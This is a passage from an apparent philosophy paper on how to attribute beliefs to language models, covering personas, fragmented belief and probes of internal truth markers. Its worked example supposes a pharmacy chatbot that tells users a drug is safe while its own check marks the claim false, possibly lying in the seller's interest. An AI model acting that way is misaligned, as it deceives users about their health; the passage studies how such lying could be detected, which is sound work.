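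One experiment tested how a persona persists, using Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that had led it to claim to be conscious. The experiment left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier replies towards the helpful assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. The persona seems to persist partly through stored activations that a reader of the transcript can't see. The result is preliminary because it comes from one model and one kind of conversation.

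Personas may also affect how an observer should read a truth marker. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction for truth gave different readings for different personas. But in the role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues found that lightly induced characters barely changed the readings. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a role such as Darwin is a thin layer over the assistant persona, while deeper changes of persona also change what the model represents as true. If so, one decoding scheme could work for every subject and still yield opposite beliefs in two conversations, so an observer would have to record which persona was active. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge, however, that the evidence for distinct personas with natural boundaries between them is still partial.

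What counts as a contradiction depends on which entity holds the beliefs. Suppose one user credibly tells a chatbot that a minister resigned last week, and another, in a separate conversation, credibly tells it that she didn't. If each conversation is a separate believer, neither contradicts itself. On the model-persona view, a single mind holds both beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, because a different experience explains each belief.

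Attributing beliefs to a narrower subject, such as one instance instead of the whole model, leaves fewer contradictions but gives an observer less to go on when a new conversation starts. Smolin and Wilder expected belief to belong partly to the model and partly to the instance, since training gives all instances much of the same knowledge while evidence and reasoning can change each one's views. Their experiments with shared passages of reasoning fit this expectation. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary. It makes sense to attribute beliefs learned in training to the model, beliefs learned from a user to the instance, and beliefs that change with the character to the persona.

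Some deny that the character in a conversation is a believer at all. Jonathan Birch argues that no lasting mind corresponds to the character, because the processing is spread over several models and servers. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. Anthropic similarly compares a pre-trained model to an author who has to model the minds of the people in a story. If fictionalism is right, "the assistant believes the drug is safe" may be true only in the way that "Hamlet believes his uncle is guilty" is.

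Congdon's more practical worry is that a model reverses its quasi-beliefs at once when told to play a villain. He thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is a prediction about the context, not a psychological state. This is a reason against attributing beliefs to the model without restriction. But if the villain's answers are consistent, an observer who knows about the prompt can still predict them by attributing beliefs to the villain.

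### A drug that is safe in one answer and unsafe in another

Suppose a user asks a pharmacy's chatbot about a new painkiller, and the chatbot answers that the drug is safe. But it answers "False" when asked to check the statement "This drug is safe", and it declines to recommend the drug when asked whether the user should take it.

Part of this behavior might be explained without dividing the model's beliefs. A cautious model could think the drug is probably safe and still decline to recommend it. For example, if the harm from an unsafe drug would count 19 times as much as the benefit of a safe one, recommending it makes sense only above a 95% probability of safety, so a model that puts the probability at 90% would decline. But that 90% doesn't explain why the model marks the claim false, unless it treats checking claims as requiring near certainty. The chatbot may also have instructions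 never to recommend medicines. The observer can test for this by asking whether it recommends a drug that it calls safe in every test. If it won't recommend that one either, its refusal to recommend the painkiller isn't evidence about whether it believes the painkiller is safe.

Suppose these explanations fail. The restricted attributions then give different accounts of the three answers.

| Attribution | What it says | What it predicts next | What it leaves undecided |
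|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | The model believes the drug is unsafe | Warnings in most other tasks | Why it called the drug safe |
| By subject | No clear verdict, since all three answers concern medicine | Nothing about this drug | How to resolve the conflict |
| By task | It believes the drug is safe when chatting, and unsafe when checking or advising | "Safe" in the next chat, "False" in the next check | Which feature of the task matters |
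| By question | It believes the drug suits most adults, and also that it has dangerous side effects | The same answer when a question is reworded | Which question each prompt raised |
| In-between belief | It has some of the dispositions that go with believing the drug is safe | More mixed behaviour of the kinds already seen | What it will do in a new kind of task |
| By instance | If the answers came from separate conversations, each instance may have its own belief | Consistent answers within each conversation | What a new user will hear |

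Restricting belief to a subject works well for System B but doesn't help here. All three answers in the table concern the same claim about the same drug, so the division has to be based on something other than subject.

The observer can test the other accounts against each other. She could ask the conversational question in ten wordings, then replace "safe" with "suitable for most adults" in both the chat and the check. If the conflict disappears when the two prompts ask the same thing, the model was answering different questions. She could also show the model its conflicting answers and ask what follows from them. Lewis revised his beliefs when he saw the conflict, and a fragmented model that can combine its fragments should do the same. If it gives up one answer but returns to it in the next conversation, the correction changed only that instance, and the trained model is still fragmented.

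Davidson's objection also matters here. In conversation, the word "safe" may just tend to follow the names of painkillers. If the model never connects the word with doses, side effects or the user's other medicines, it may have only a habit of calling the drug safe in conversation, not a belief that it is. The observer could ask the model, without mentioning safety, whether someone with kidney disease could take the drug for a month. An answer that follows from the drug being safe would suggest that the model does believe this in conversation.

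### What restricted belief costs

An observer who has checked her method on claims about cities can't assume that it works on claims about drugs. She also can't infer what the model believed during a chat from a correct reading taken during the check. If a model had separate internal markers of truth for 20 subjects, and each behaved differently in five kinds of context, she would need 100 separate checks. A much smaller sample might be enough if one marker worked everywhere.

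This affects how we judge honesty. Lying is, roughly, saying something you believe is false in order to mislead someone. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, a test of lying in language models, therefore assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs. The test compares the belief a model states when asked with what it says under pressure in other prompts. If the model's beliefs vary with the prompt, the two answers could differ even though both were sincere.

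The chatbot's "False" shows what it could work out when asked to check. Its earlier answer was a lie only if the belief that the drug was unsafe was active when it called the drug safe. A probe could provide evidence of this if researchers had already shown that it worked on medical claims in conversation. They would apply it to the model's activations from when it wrote the earlier answer. A reading of "false" would support the charge of lying, though it wouldn't show that the model meant to mislead. A reading of "true" would suggest an error of the kind that Yang and Jia studied.

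Attributing a belief also depends on who is supposed to hold it. If the two answers came from separate conversations, one instance's check is weak evidence of what the other knew. If the user had asked for a scene with a dishonest doctor, the statement would belong to the character, and nobody would have lied. Even if fictionalism is right about personas, a pharmacy that offers a chatbot for medical advice can't use this excuse, because its customers don't know they are reading fiction.

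Fragmentation could become too easy an excuse for false statements, but an observer can look at when they occur. Suppose the chatbot calls the drug safe in 90 of 100 conversations when its instructions say that the pharmacy sells it, and in only 10 of 100 when they don't, while the check returns "False" every time. Then the error occurs mostly when it serves the pharmacy's interest, as one would expect of a lie. This doesn't prove that the chatbot is lying, since instructions about selling might make the model write like an advertisement and sincerely get the claim wrong. A probe reading from the sales conversations would help to decide between these explanations.

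The user may be harmed in either case. A developer who knows about the split can make the chatbot run the check before it answers, without first deciding whether it lied. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that we don't always need to measure a system's belief to trust it, for example when it reports its own uncertainty reliably. This chatbot doesn't report its uncertainty reliably, because it told the user without qualification that the drug was safe.
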